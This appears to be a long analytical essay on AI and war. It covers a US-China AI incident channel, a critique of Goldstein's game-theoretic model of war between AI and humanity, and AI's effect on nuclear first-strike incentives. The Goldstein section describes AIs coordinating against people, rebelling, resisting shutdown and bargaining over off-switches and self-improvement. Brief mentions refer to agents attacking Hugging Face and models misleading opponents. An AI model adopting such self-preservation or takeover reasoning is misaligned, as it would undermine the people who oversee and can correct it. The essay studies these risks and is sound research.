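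The two countries announced the channel on 25 and 26 September, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use the term. President Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI, so the difference probably won't affect which incidents the channel covers.

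Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week earlier, Bessent had still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

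Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue and were preparing for it through their trade talks.

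Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but many more alerts, so officials might miss a serious one. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report incidents. Without those reports, a government couldn't warn the other about a runaway agent.

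A channel also can't guarantee that its messages are true. In RAND's scenario, China would probably blame an AI whether or not China was guilty. Suppose the United States initially puts the chance that an AI did it at 10%, and expects China to send a message blaming an AI 90% of the time if innocent and 50% if guilty. Receiving the message raises the chance only to about 17%, so with the values used earlier, retaliation is still better than cooperation. If the message had to include evidence that a guilty China could produce only 20% of the time, the chance would rise to 33% and cooperation would be better. Captured copies of the agent and records of its activity on Chinese networks might be such evidence if American analysts could check them. But sharing them could expose weaknesses in China's systems, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect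 such information.

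## Goldstein's model of war between AI and humanity

The United States and China can set up a channel for AI incidents because each has a government that can make promises and usually keep them. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers conflicts in which AI itself is a party. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (*AI and Society*, 2025) applies a model that political scientists built to explain wars between states. Goldstein concludes that AI and humanity would be unusually likely to fight, even if both acted rationally.

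Goldstein describes his approach as structural. He looks at relative power and the incentives that come with it, and leaves out leaders' motives and the influence of special interests because nobody can say much about either in a future war. This approach is close to Waltz's third image. But Waltz's theory starts with a set of units already in place, while Goldstein first has to show that AI could be such a unit.

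### The kind of AI Goldstein has in mind

Goldstein limits his argument to AI that could substitute for human workers across much of the economy. He assumes that its goals conflict with humanity's, that it can reason strategically, and that its power is roughly at the human level.

Goldstein gives two main reasons to expect conflicting goals. First, developers can't directly give a system a goal, because it picks up its goals during training, and a goal that works well there may lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. Second, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so even AIs with harmless goals might compete with people for them. He uses "strategic reasoning" to mean anticipating others' decisions and planning around them. Payne's tournament has since provided better evidence of this than Goldstein had, because the models forecast their opponents' moves and sometimes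 misled them.

The assumption about power restricts the model to a wide middle range of AIs. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. But Goldstein defines human-level power by the range of things a person can do, and no single person can fight a state. To fight one, an AI with human-level power would need many others to act with it, or control of a great deal of money and computing power.

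### How AIs might act together

Goldstein thinks AIs could coordinate before they had a government. They could agree on aims through online polls, pool money in cryptocurrencies, and use cyberattacks to punish AIs that refused to cooperate. In the sequence he sketches, AIs might begin with labor strikes against the companies that employ them, and then jointly pay for research that benefits them all. Later they might adopt voting rules and fund a police force to protect AIs from people and from rogue AIs. Once that force could hold off a small state, it could also enforce taxes. Very large AI corporations might gain the same powers in a different way.

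Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein thinks AIs could also rebel inside existing states, particularly if people had in effect enslaved them. Even loosely coordinated AIs could fight as guerrillas, and a successful rebellion in a weak state might produce the first AI state.

Goldstein intends his analysis to cover a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a union, company or government made up of different AIs. He argues that the internal structure of these actors "will matter less than the structures of the game they are playing". Waltz makes much the same claim about states. One can test Goldstein's claim by identifying the abilities players need at each step of the game.

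### The bargaining range

Because war destroys things that both sides want, two states that agreed on how a war would probably go would both do better to divide the disputed goods according to their chances of winning than to fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon objected that the usual theories don't adequately explain what stops leaders from finding such a deal. He concluded that only two explanations work for rational states. Either they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they face a commitment problem, which means they can't trust each other to keep a deal that both prefer to war.

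Suppose A and B dispute a pot worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the fighting destroys a share d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Each side will accept any share worth at least as much to it as war, so A's share must be at least p(1 − d) and at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer any division between these limits to war, and these divisions form the bargaining range. Its width is d, the share of the pot that war would destroy.

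If A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The preprint of Goldstein's article gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but this is what B expects from war. The upper limit should be what is left for A after B gets that amount. In this example, the preprint's formula would make both limits 0.4. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on a range existing whenever war is destructive and the two sides agree about the odds.

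### Disagreement about the odds

The range can disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. The least A will accept depends on A's estimate of its own chance of winning, while the most B will leave it depends on B's estimate of that chance. There is no deal if A's estimate is higher than B's by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2). Suppose A thinks it has a 70% chance and B thinks A has a 40% chance. A will demand at least 0.56, but B will leave it no more than 0.52. If A thought its chance was 60%, it would settle for 0.48, and they could still agree. The more destructive the war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about the odds and still have a deal both would accept. If it would destroy half the pot, no disagreement about the odds could rule out a deal.

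Goldstein thinks an AI's chances of winning a war against humanity would be unusually hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There has never been a war between people and AIs, and such a war might involve control of data and networks more than territory. Some weapons that work on people, such as germs and poison gas, may do nothing to an AI. People also understand little about how AI systems form plans, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in new surroundings.

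These difficulties would make both sides uncertain, but uncertain parties can still agree on the odds. Goldstein recognises this and gives three reasons why they might disagree. AIs and people may analyse the same data differently. Each side may bluff. And many people may assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

Only the bluffing fits comfortably with Goldstein's claim that war could break out between rational parties. Fearon cites a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that two parties who know they are both rational can't knowingly disagree about the odds, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise its own. A lasting disagreement therefore requires either private information that one side has reason to hide or a party that isn't fully rational. Leaders who are certain of beating an AI because they can't take it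 seriously are overconfident. Their misjudgement would be the cause of the war, which is a first-image explanation.

Disagreement about the odds also explains the start of a war better than its length. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell cites Fearon's finding that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength and resolve. People and AIs would probably learn about each other by fighting too, unless the AIs changed so fast that each lesson was soon out of date.

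### Preventive war

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. A declining side may attack while it still has the advantage, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Goldstein considers this kind of preventive war a particular danger with AI, because humanity's position could decline quickly.

Suppose a conflict has two rounds, with a pot worth 1 in each. War in the first round settles both rounds and destroys 20% of each pot. Humanity has an 80% chance of winning in the first round but only a 20% chance in the second. War in the first round is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28, to humanity. If humanity keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first round, and only if the AI gives up the whole pot. In the second round, fighting would be worth 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, to humanity, so an AI that can dictate terms would offer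 0.16 and keep the rest. Peace is then worth at most 1.16, so humanity does better to attack in the first round.

Both sides could do better than this. If the AI promised humanity 0.3 in the second round, peace would be worth 1.3 to humanity and 0.7 to the AI, which could expect only 0.32 from war now. But once the second round began, humanity would have no good alternative, and the AI could cut its offer to 0.16. Humanity can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise, even though the AI would bind itself if it could.

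The result depends on how far humanity's position declines, how long the future lasts and which side gets better terms in the later bargain. The table gives humanity's payoffs when its chance of winning is 20% in every round after the first.

| Humanity's chance now | Rounds | War now | Most from peace if the AI dictates later terms | Most from peace if humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
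| 80% | 3 | 1.92 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 2 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 70% | 3 | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.72 |

With two rounds and a starting chance of 70%, humanity can do better by keeping the peace even if the AI dictates the later terms. A third round makes war more attractive, because victory now would secure more of the future. With three rounds and a starting chance of 80%, humanity would attack even if it expected to dictate the terms itself. Under Powell's general condition for an indefinite conflict between patient parties, war follows if the shift in a single round, multiplied by 1 − d, is larger than d, the share that war destroys. When war destroys 20%, the shift must again be more than 25 points.

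A slow decline in humanity's chance of winning is much less dangerous than a sudden one. If it fell from 80% to 20% in six steps of ten points, no step would meet Powell's condition, and the two sides could adjust their deal after each one. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden gains. He points to research in which language models given more computing power abruptly succeeded at tasks they had failed before, and to the possibility that AIs will speed up their own improvement. But a sudden jump in a test score doesn't show that the balance of power has jumped, because, as Goldstein has already said, nobody can translate a test score into a chance of victory.

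Some agreements would themselves shift power. Whoever holds high ground such as the Golan Heights can use it to demand more later, so neither side wants to concede it. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in deciding whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off-switch. He says there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because a limited right to it would still produce a limited shift in power. But bargaining can handle a limited shift, as he acknowledges when he cites Fearon's later work on gradual changes. An off-switch is harder to divide, though people could keep one for some machines and give it up for others.

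### Why an AI war might be hard to limit

States at war often limit the fighting. During the Korean War, China and the United States kept it away from each other's territory. Goldstein borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's explanation that enemies can settle on limits without discussing them if some limits stand out to both sides. Schelling called these focal points. For example, if people are offered a prize for all choosing the same positive number without talking, most pick 1. In war, a coastline, a border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point.

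Goldstein models the choice between limited and unlimited war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. A focal point gives both sides a reason to think this.

A focal point works best if it protects something both sides have. An army may spare the enemy's cities because it wants its own to survive, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or farmland to protect in return. Its data centres may also stand inside human cities, so people could not bomb them without killing other people. Distance makes it harder for armies to reach each other, but it would hardly separate people from AIs that use the same networks.

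The lack of focal points better explains why a war might escalate than why it would begin. Powell regards coordination failures as at best a weak explanation for war, since they leave unclear why the parties would settle on a worse outcome when a better one is available. The prospect of unlimited war could also help prevent one from starting. By Goldstein's figures, a limited war destroys 20% of what is at stake and an unlimited one destroys 80%. If each side is equally likely to win, the bargaining range would widen from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Missing focal points might therefore make war between AI and humanity less likely but much worse if it happened.

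### Whether a swarm could keep a bargain

So far the AI has been a single player that knows its own minimum, makes one offer and keeps or breaks its word. Fearon's explanations are for players of this kind, and he says in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" might be a more accurate label. Powell describes a mechanism in which rival factions inside a state can't commit to a division of the benefits at home, and shifts in power between them lead to a war abroad that a unitary state would have avoided. So the parties' internal structure can determine whether they fight, even when the game between them stays the same.

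A swarm would have particular trouble keeping its side of a deal. Suppose humanity expects 0.4 from war, and AIs offer a settlement that gives it 0.5. If the settlement collapses after humanity hands over computing power, humanity ends up with 0.2. It should accept only if the AIs are more than two-thirds likely to keep the deal. A government of AIs that could punish defectors might well be that reliable. But if 1,200 agents decided independently, and any one of them could restart the war, humanity would need to be about 99.97% sure that each one would keep the deal.

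Agents that are copies of one model would not decide independently, which might make a swarm of them easier to trust. If all of them always made the same choice, trusting the swarm would be no harder than trusting one agent. But a few of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted differently from the rest, even though most were copies of one model. A small minority that kept fighting could easily ruin a peace that the majority wanted.

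Goldstein is right that AIs would need very little government to fight. But they would need more to make peace, and his model depends on their being able to do so, because it explains war as the failure to reach a deal that was possible. His claim about structure therefore holds for a single agent or an AI government, and perhaps for a well-run company. A loose swarm may have nobody able to make a deal, in which case the main cause of a war would be how the AIs were organised, as in Waltz's second image.

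### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests a remedy for each cause of war. To reduce disagreement about the odds of winning, he wants better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems reach their decisions, wargames, and AIs that analyse evidence in ways people would recognise. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AIs from improving other AIs. To create focal points, he would make AIs more like people, perhaps by giving them bodies, separating civilian AIs from military ones or granting them a territory such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a price list in advance, in which each human city, for instance, might correspond to a particular group of AI computers.

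Better measurement could backfire by revealing a decline that humanity had not expected. In the two-round example, humanity has an 80% chance of winning now, and the AI dictates later terms. Humanity can prefer peace as long as it expects at least a 35% chance of winning later. If new tests lowered that forecast from 40% to 20%, humanity would have a reason to attack. Powell makes a similar point about the late 1930s, when Britain moved closer to war as it learned more about Hitler. Measurement would be safer combined with limits on growth, though a government would have to enforce those limits on developers, including those in other countries.

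Some of the remedies also conflict with one another. A territory would give AIs something to lose and a visible border, but it would also give them a base from which to demand more. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs, which would make it harder for them to combine against humanity, but also harder for them to agree on a peace and enforce it. In one passage he wants to discourage a separate AI government, and in another he considers creating a democratic AI state. Which of these is better depends on whether people expect to prevent AIs from becoming powerful or to live with AIs that already are.

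He also proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they could trade with people and would have more to lose from war. This seems the most promising remedy while human institutions remain stronger. A court could enforce a contract with a single AI, so no one would need to speak for all AIs, and the relationship would no longer be anarchic. But the AIs would have to trust people not to repeal their rights, and people would have to trust the AIs to keep obeying the courts once they no longer needed to. Legal rights would therefore postpone the commitment problem, perhaps for a long time, but not remove it.

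Goldstein's hope that democratic AIs would keep the peace has weaker support. Kant expected citizens to oppose wars in which they might die, but an AI with a backup might not fear death in the same way. If AIs had learned to settle disputes by compromise, that habit could still restrain a democratic AI state.

### AIs with no common cause, no resources or no need to bargain

Goldstein assumes that each AI's goals conflict with humanity's, but that doesn't mean the AIs would agree with one another. Two badly trained AIs could have quite different goals and compete for the same computers. Some might do better by siding with people. The conflict would then have several parties, with humans and AIs on more than one side. A two-player model would leave out the most important decisions.

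However, the history of alliances suggests that a common goal isn't necessary. Waltz observes that allies usually share a fear of some other state. AIs that agreed on nothing else might all want to stop people from shutting them down. Such an alliance would probably be fragile, and people could try to break it up by promising some of its members safety.

AIs may also have nothing of their own to bargain with. They currently run on companies' computers, and any money they handle belongs to someone else. This alone doesn't make the model useless, because a party with nothing may still prefer war if it has some chance of winning. An AI with a 5% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the pot would accept any offer of at least 4% of the original pot. But an AI whose owner can switch it off has almost no chance of winning, and the owner doesn't need to offer it anything. The model becomes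 relevant only when AIs control computers that people can't easily reclaim.

AIs may be so strong that they don't need to bargain. Suppose an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the pot. The bargaining range for the AI's share would run from about 0.98 to 0.99, so a deal would still be possible but would leave humanity at most 2% of the pot. An AI that felt certain of winning would leave humanity no more than 1%. Goldstein accepts that his model doesn't apply to AIs far stronger than people. This limitation is more serious than he allows, because he also argues that AI power could grow very fast. If so, AIs might quickly pass through the middle range of power, where bargaining is useful.

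### Whether AI could be one of Waltz's units

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz agreed that states had never been the only actors in world politics. He defined the structure in terms of states because a theorist describes a system by its major actors, much as an economist describes a market by its largest firms. States also set the terms on which others, such as multinational companies, do business, and they can change those terms when enough is at stake. Waltz thought theorists would need different units only if other actors came to rival the great powers, not just a few weaker states. He added that states seldom die, whereas firms often do.

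AI doesn't meet these conditions today. Governments can regulate or close the companies that run AI systems, and developers replace their models frequently. Being able to fight a war would not be enough, since Waltz notes that tribes, empires and street gangs have all fought wars. An AI state or corporation that no great power could coerce would meet Waltz's standard, but the AI police force that Goldstein imagines would not, even though it could resist a small state.

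Waltz also assumes that each state is a single actor that wants at least to survive. Goldstein has a reason to think AIs would want to survive too, because an AI that has been switched off can't pursue its goals. But an AI might not mind losing one copy of itself if other copies would pursue the same goal. Threatening that copy would then not deter it, and people would have to find out what the copies as a group were trying to preserve.

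Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie considered a world with such actors in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They expected shared norms to keep relations between countries fairly stable as long as people remained the major actors, even with AI advisers. They thought a new disequilibrium would replace the balance of power if AI became a "practically independent political, diplomatic, and military set of entities".

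Waltz's theory suggests a less dramatic result. A new great power changes the distribution of capabilities but doesn't end anarchy, and under the theory the other powers should arm and form alliances against it. The United States and China might cooperate more closely than they do now if both feared an AI state. But arming and building alliances usually takes years. Kissinger and his co-authors would be right if AIs gained power faster than governments could respond, or if one government tried to use the AIs against its rivals instead of joining those rivals against the AIs.

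## AI and the fear of a first strike between nuclear powers

In Goldstein's model, AI makes war more likely by becoming a party to it. AI could also make war more likely while remaining an ordinary tool, by giving two nuclear powers more to fear from each other. If software could find the submarines and missile trucks that each side hides, both governments would have a new reason to attack first in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused one.

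### Why hidden weapons keep the peace

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If two rivals both have this capability, neither can attack the other without being devastated in return. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this is much of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so a state with a few hundred well-hidden warheads can deter one with thousands.

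In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described how states protect their nuclear weapons. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which the United States ruled out because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their roads. To defeat these precautions, an attacker would have to destroy every weapon at once, cut the links between leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever the victim launched in reply.

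*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, helps explain why hiding weapons can reduce tension between rivals when most other military measures would increase it. Jervis thought the security dilemma, in which one state's protection threatens another, was worst when attacking was easier than defending and nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels, so a submarine whose missiles can destroy cities but not silos is defensive in effect, because it protects its owner without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate. A missile shield is offensive in effect because it threatens that ability.

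AI surveillance is a troublesome technology by Jervis's standard because a rival can't tell from outside whether it is being used for defense or attack. Satellites and software that warn a government of an attack could also pick out targets for one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list this kind of overlap between defensive and offensive actions among the things they would ask about any new technology.

### How better tracking could lead a defensive state to strike

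In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described a scenario in which AI lets some states process far more data and so track missiles, submarines and command posts that used to be safe. A government that fears losing its weapons then comes under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are purely defensive. The fighting that follows might involve no AI at all, but they would still say that AI had raised the risk of war, because it had changed the situation in which the leaders made their decisions. They left open how plausible the scenario was.

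To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states have 100 launchers each. If a first strike has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, about 50 will survive. If AI raises that chance to 95%, about five will. Suppose also that a state suffers 100 units of harm if it is struck first. If it strikes first, it suffers 95 units when 50 enemy launchers survive to retaliate, but only 40 when five do.

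A state that waits expects to lose 100q, where q is the chance that the other side is about to attack. It does better to strike first only if it expects to lose less than 100q by doing so. It should therefore strike only if it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming when its tracking is poor, or more than 40% sure when its tracking is good.

Neither state has become more aggressive, and both would still prefer peace, in which they lose nothing. But a government that sees an even chance of war would wait in the first case and attack in the second. Each government also knows that the other's threshold for attacking has fallen, which gives it another reason to expect an attack.

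If only one side has the AI, the effect on its rival is smaller. The rival would still face about 50 surviving launchers if it struck first, so its losses would still be 95. If it were struck first, its losses might be 120 instead of 100, because it would lose nearly all its weapons and have to surrender. Its threshold for striking first would fall from 95% to about 79%. It would probably do better to scatter its launchers or prepare to fire them at the first warning, but the side with the AI could mistake either step for preparation to attack.

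### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this with the railway schedules of 1914, which pushed governments to mobilise quickly and completely. A country that started late risked meeting an enemy that had already assembled. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so even a defensive Russian mobilisation used up time that Germany needed.

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that the mobilization schedules drew statesmen into a general war they had not wanted. One episode seems to support him. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, who briefly hoped that France would stay out, asked to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that the army could not improvise such a move. But after the war, the general who had run the railway section published a book arguing that the railways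 could have carried it out.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91) that the leaders were not trapped. Russian ministers understood that general mobilisation would very probably mean war, and ordered it anyway. Historians influenced by Fritz Fischer put more weight on German ambitions and think German leaders accepted or even wanted war.

Trachtenberg's objection weakens Taylor's argument more than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. Theirs requires only that the railways made waiting more dangerous, because leaders who understand this may decide to attack first while still in control of events. Fischer's account is harder to reconcile with their argument. The illustration assumes that both states prefer peace to a successful attack. If German leaders did not, the timetables affected when the war began and how it spread more than whether it happened.

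### Whether AI can find submarines and missile trucks

Officials and experts in several countries take the danger to hidden nuclear forces seriously. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that warned of advances in anti-submarine warfare and proposed putting some American missiles on road-mobile launchers as insurance. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who reported in 2018 that China and Russia feared for their mobile launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command centres as well as nuclear weapons. These sources are good evidence of what governments worry about, but none shows that anyone can reliably track hidden forces.

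In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubted that anyone would be able to find an enemy's missile submarines reliably. Submarines patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that two have occasionally collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. But covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American arms-control officials, likewise lists transparent oceans, in which submarines could no longer hide, among future capabilities.

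Missile trucks are easier for AI to find. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures to train a system on. AI might shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard. But even without AI as good as the attacker's, the owner can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving the trucks faster.

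Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side searching for it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. A state that knew roughly how the enemy's software recognised a launcher could design decoys to fool it. If the decoys worked, many launchers might escape detection at once, because the software would make the same mistake each time.

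An attacker also couldn't test the complete plan, because rehearsing against real submarines or command networks might look like the start of a war. The victim might retaliate even after losing its government. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do in that case, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory attack if the leadership appeared to have been destroyed.

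Disarming a rival completely would be difficult even with accurate detection. If the rival had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 95% chance of finding each one, with independent errors, it would find all 100 less than 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

### The case that an AI lead could make a first strike possible

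In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) accepts that no country can carry out a disarming strike today, but thinks the main obstacle is cost. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work that makes military hardware expensive. A country well ahead in AI could then afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors to stop any surviving missiles.

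Each improvement would make the others more useful. A defence that stopped four missiles out of five would let ten through if 50 survived the first strike, but only one if five survived. Pimpale also expects missiles to become accurate enough to use small warheads. An attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might have fewer scruples about ordering it.

His argument relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender loses the arms race. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the missile's owner would lose instead.

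That would be a hundredfold fall in price, whereas Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor and the missile would cost the same, and the missile's owner could still add decoys, which cost less than missiles. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his own figures. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two space-launch companies whose accounts he uses. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the companies would still pay 31% to 51% of their present costs. To reach a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. This isn't impossible, because Pimpale points out that production includes a lot of office work and that many components are expensive because so few are made, but it would require much more than automating the engineers.

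Pimpale also assumes that the weaker country would respond slowly, and this may be where he and the sceptics differ most. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. They think this could happen and open a dangerous window, particularly if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was at times very good at following Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the United States never had enough of an advantage to disarm the Soviet Union, and did not try.

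### How much a few surviving missiles matter

The fall in the attacker's loss from striking first, from 95 to 40, is the most disputable number in the illustration. Many academic deterrence theorists would reject it because they think even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine-tenths would gain an attacker little. If five surviving launchers still meant a loss of 90 for the attacker, better tracking would lower the threshold only from 95% to 90%.

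The American government has long taken a different view, which strategists call damage limitation. On this view, losing two cities is terrible but very different from losing 20, so it makes sense to threaten the enemy's weapons even if some would survive. Better tracking would matter much more to a government with this view. Winter-Levy described the disagreement as political rather than technical because it concerns how much damage leaders would accept.

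The sceptics' case is strongest against the idea that AI would let one country dominate the rest. No sane president would launch hundreds of warheads at a peaceful rival because of an untested program's output, and a loss of 40 is far too high when the alternative is peace. But the first-strike argument concerns a crisis in which leaders already half expect an attack. They would compare striking first with being struck first, and might settle for an attack that left some missiles intact. Doubts about the software would make them more cautious, but perhaps not cautious enough. Suppose a leader sees an 80% chance that the AI works and a 20% chance that decoys have fooled it, and that striking first would mean a loss of 40 in the first case and 95 in the second. The expected loss is then 51, so the chance of an enemy attack above which striking first looks better rises only from 40% to 51%.

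### Acting on beliefs about AI

A government may also react to a capability that its rival doesn't have. Pimpale expects that if leaders came to believe that AI threatened their deterrent, they would build more weapons, shorten the time allowed for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, long before anyone had finished building the satellites. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, without waiting for the first warhead to land. Even an attacker with perfect tracking couldn't destroy those missiles in time, but a faulty sensor could trigger a nuclear launch. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

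Some states already have very little time to judge whether they are under nuclear attack. Su and colleagues report that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The United States has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and a retired Chinese missile officer has said that China can retaliate before enemy weapons land. But Su and colleagues note that nobody has directly linked AI to these preparations, so they are not yet evidence that fear of AI has changed how nuclear forces operate.

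Winter-Levy worries about the side effects of preserving deterrence, because the steps that make a disarming strike harder also make an accidental launch more likely. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears eavesdropping may send fewer messages to its forces, and one that fears losing its command posts may let junior officers launch missiles.

Beliefs about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have similar effects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that it is seriously dangerous for countries to believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that expects to lose everything by coming second has a reason to act before the race ends, whether or not the advantage is real. *Infinite Potential—Insights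 from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the winner may not gain such an advantage. On its account, the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and if AGI threatens deterrence, other countries will take great risks to preserve it, whoever wins.

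The incentives could be bad even without such beliefs. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China, beginning with a simple game in which both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Later versions add "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that they never explain exactly how AI superweapons would upset the balance of power. The proposal would also require both governments to agree on what deserved sabotage, since an attack on a data centre could itself start a war.

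Frelinger and Mueller draw instead on what stabilised the Cold War. A state that can ride out a nuclear attack, meaning absorb it before responding, has no need to hurry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They don't present this as a plan for either winning the race or slowing it. By Jervis's standard, resilience is the better half of the strategy because spare data centres, like hidden submarines, protect their owner without threatening anyone. Tools for countering a rival's forces might look to that rival like preparations for a first strike.

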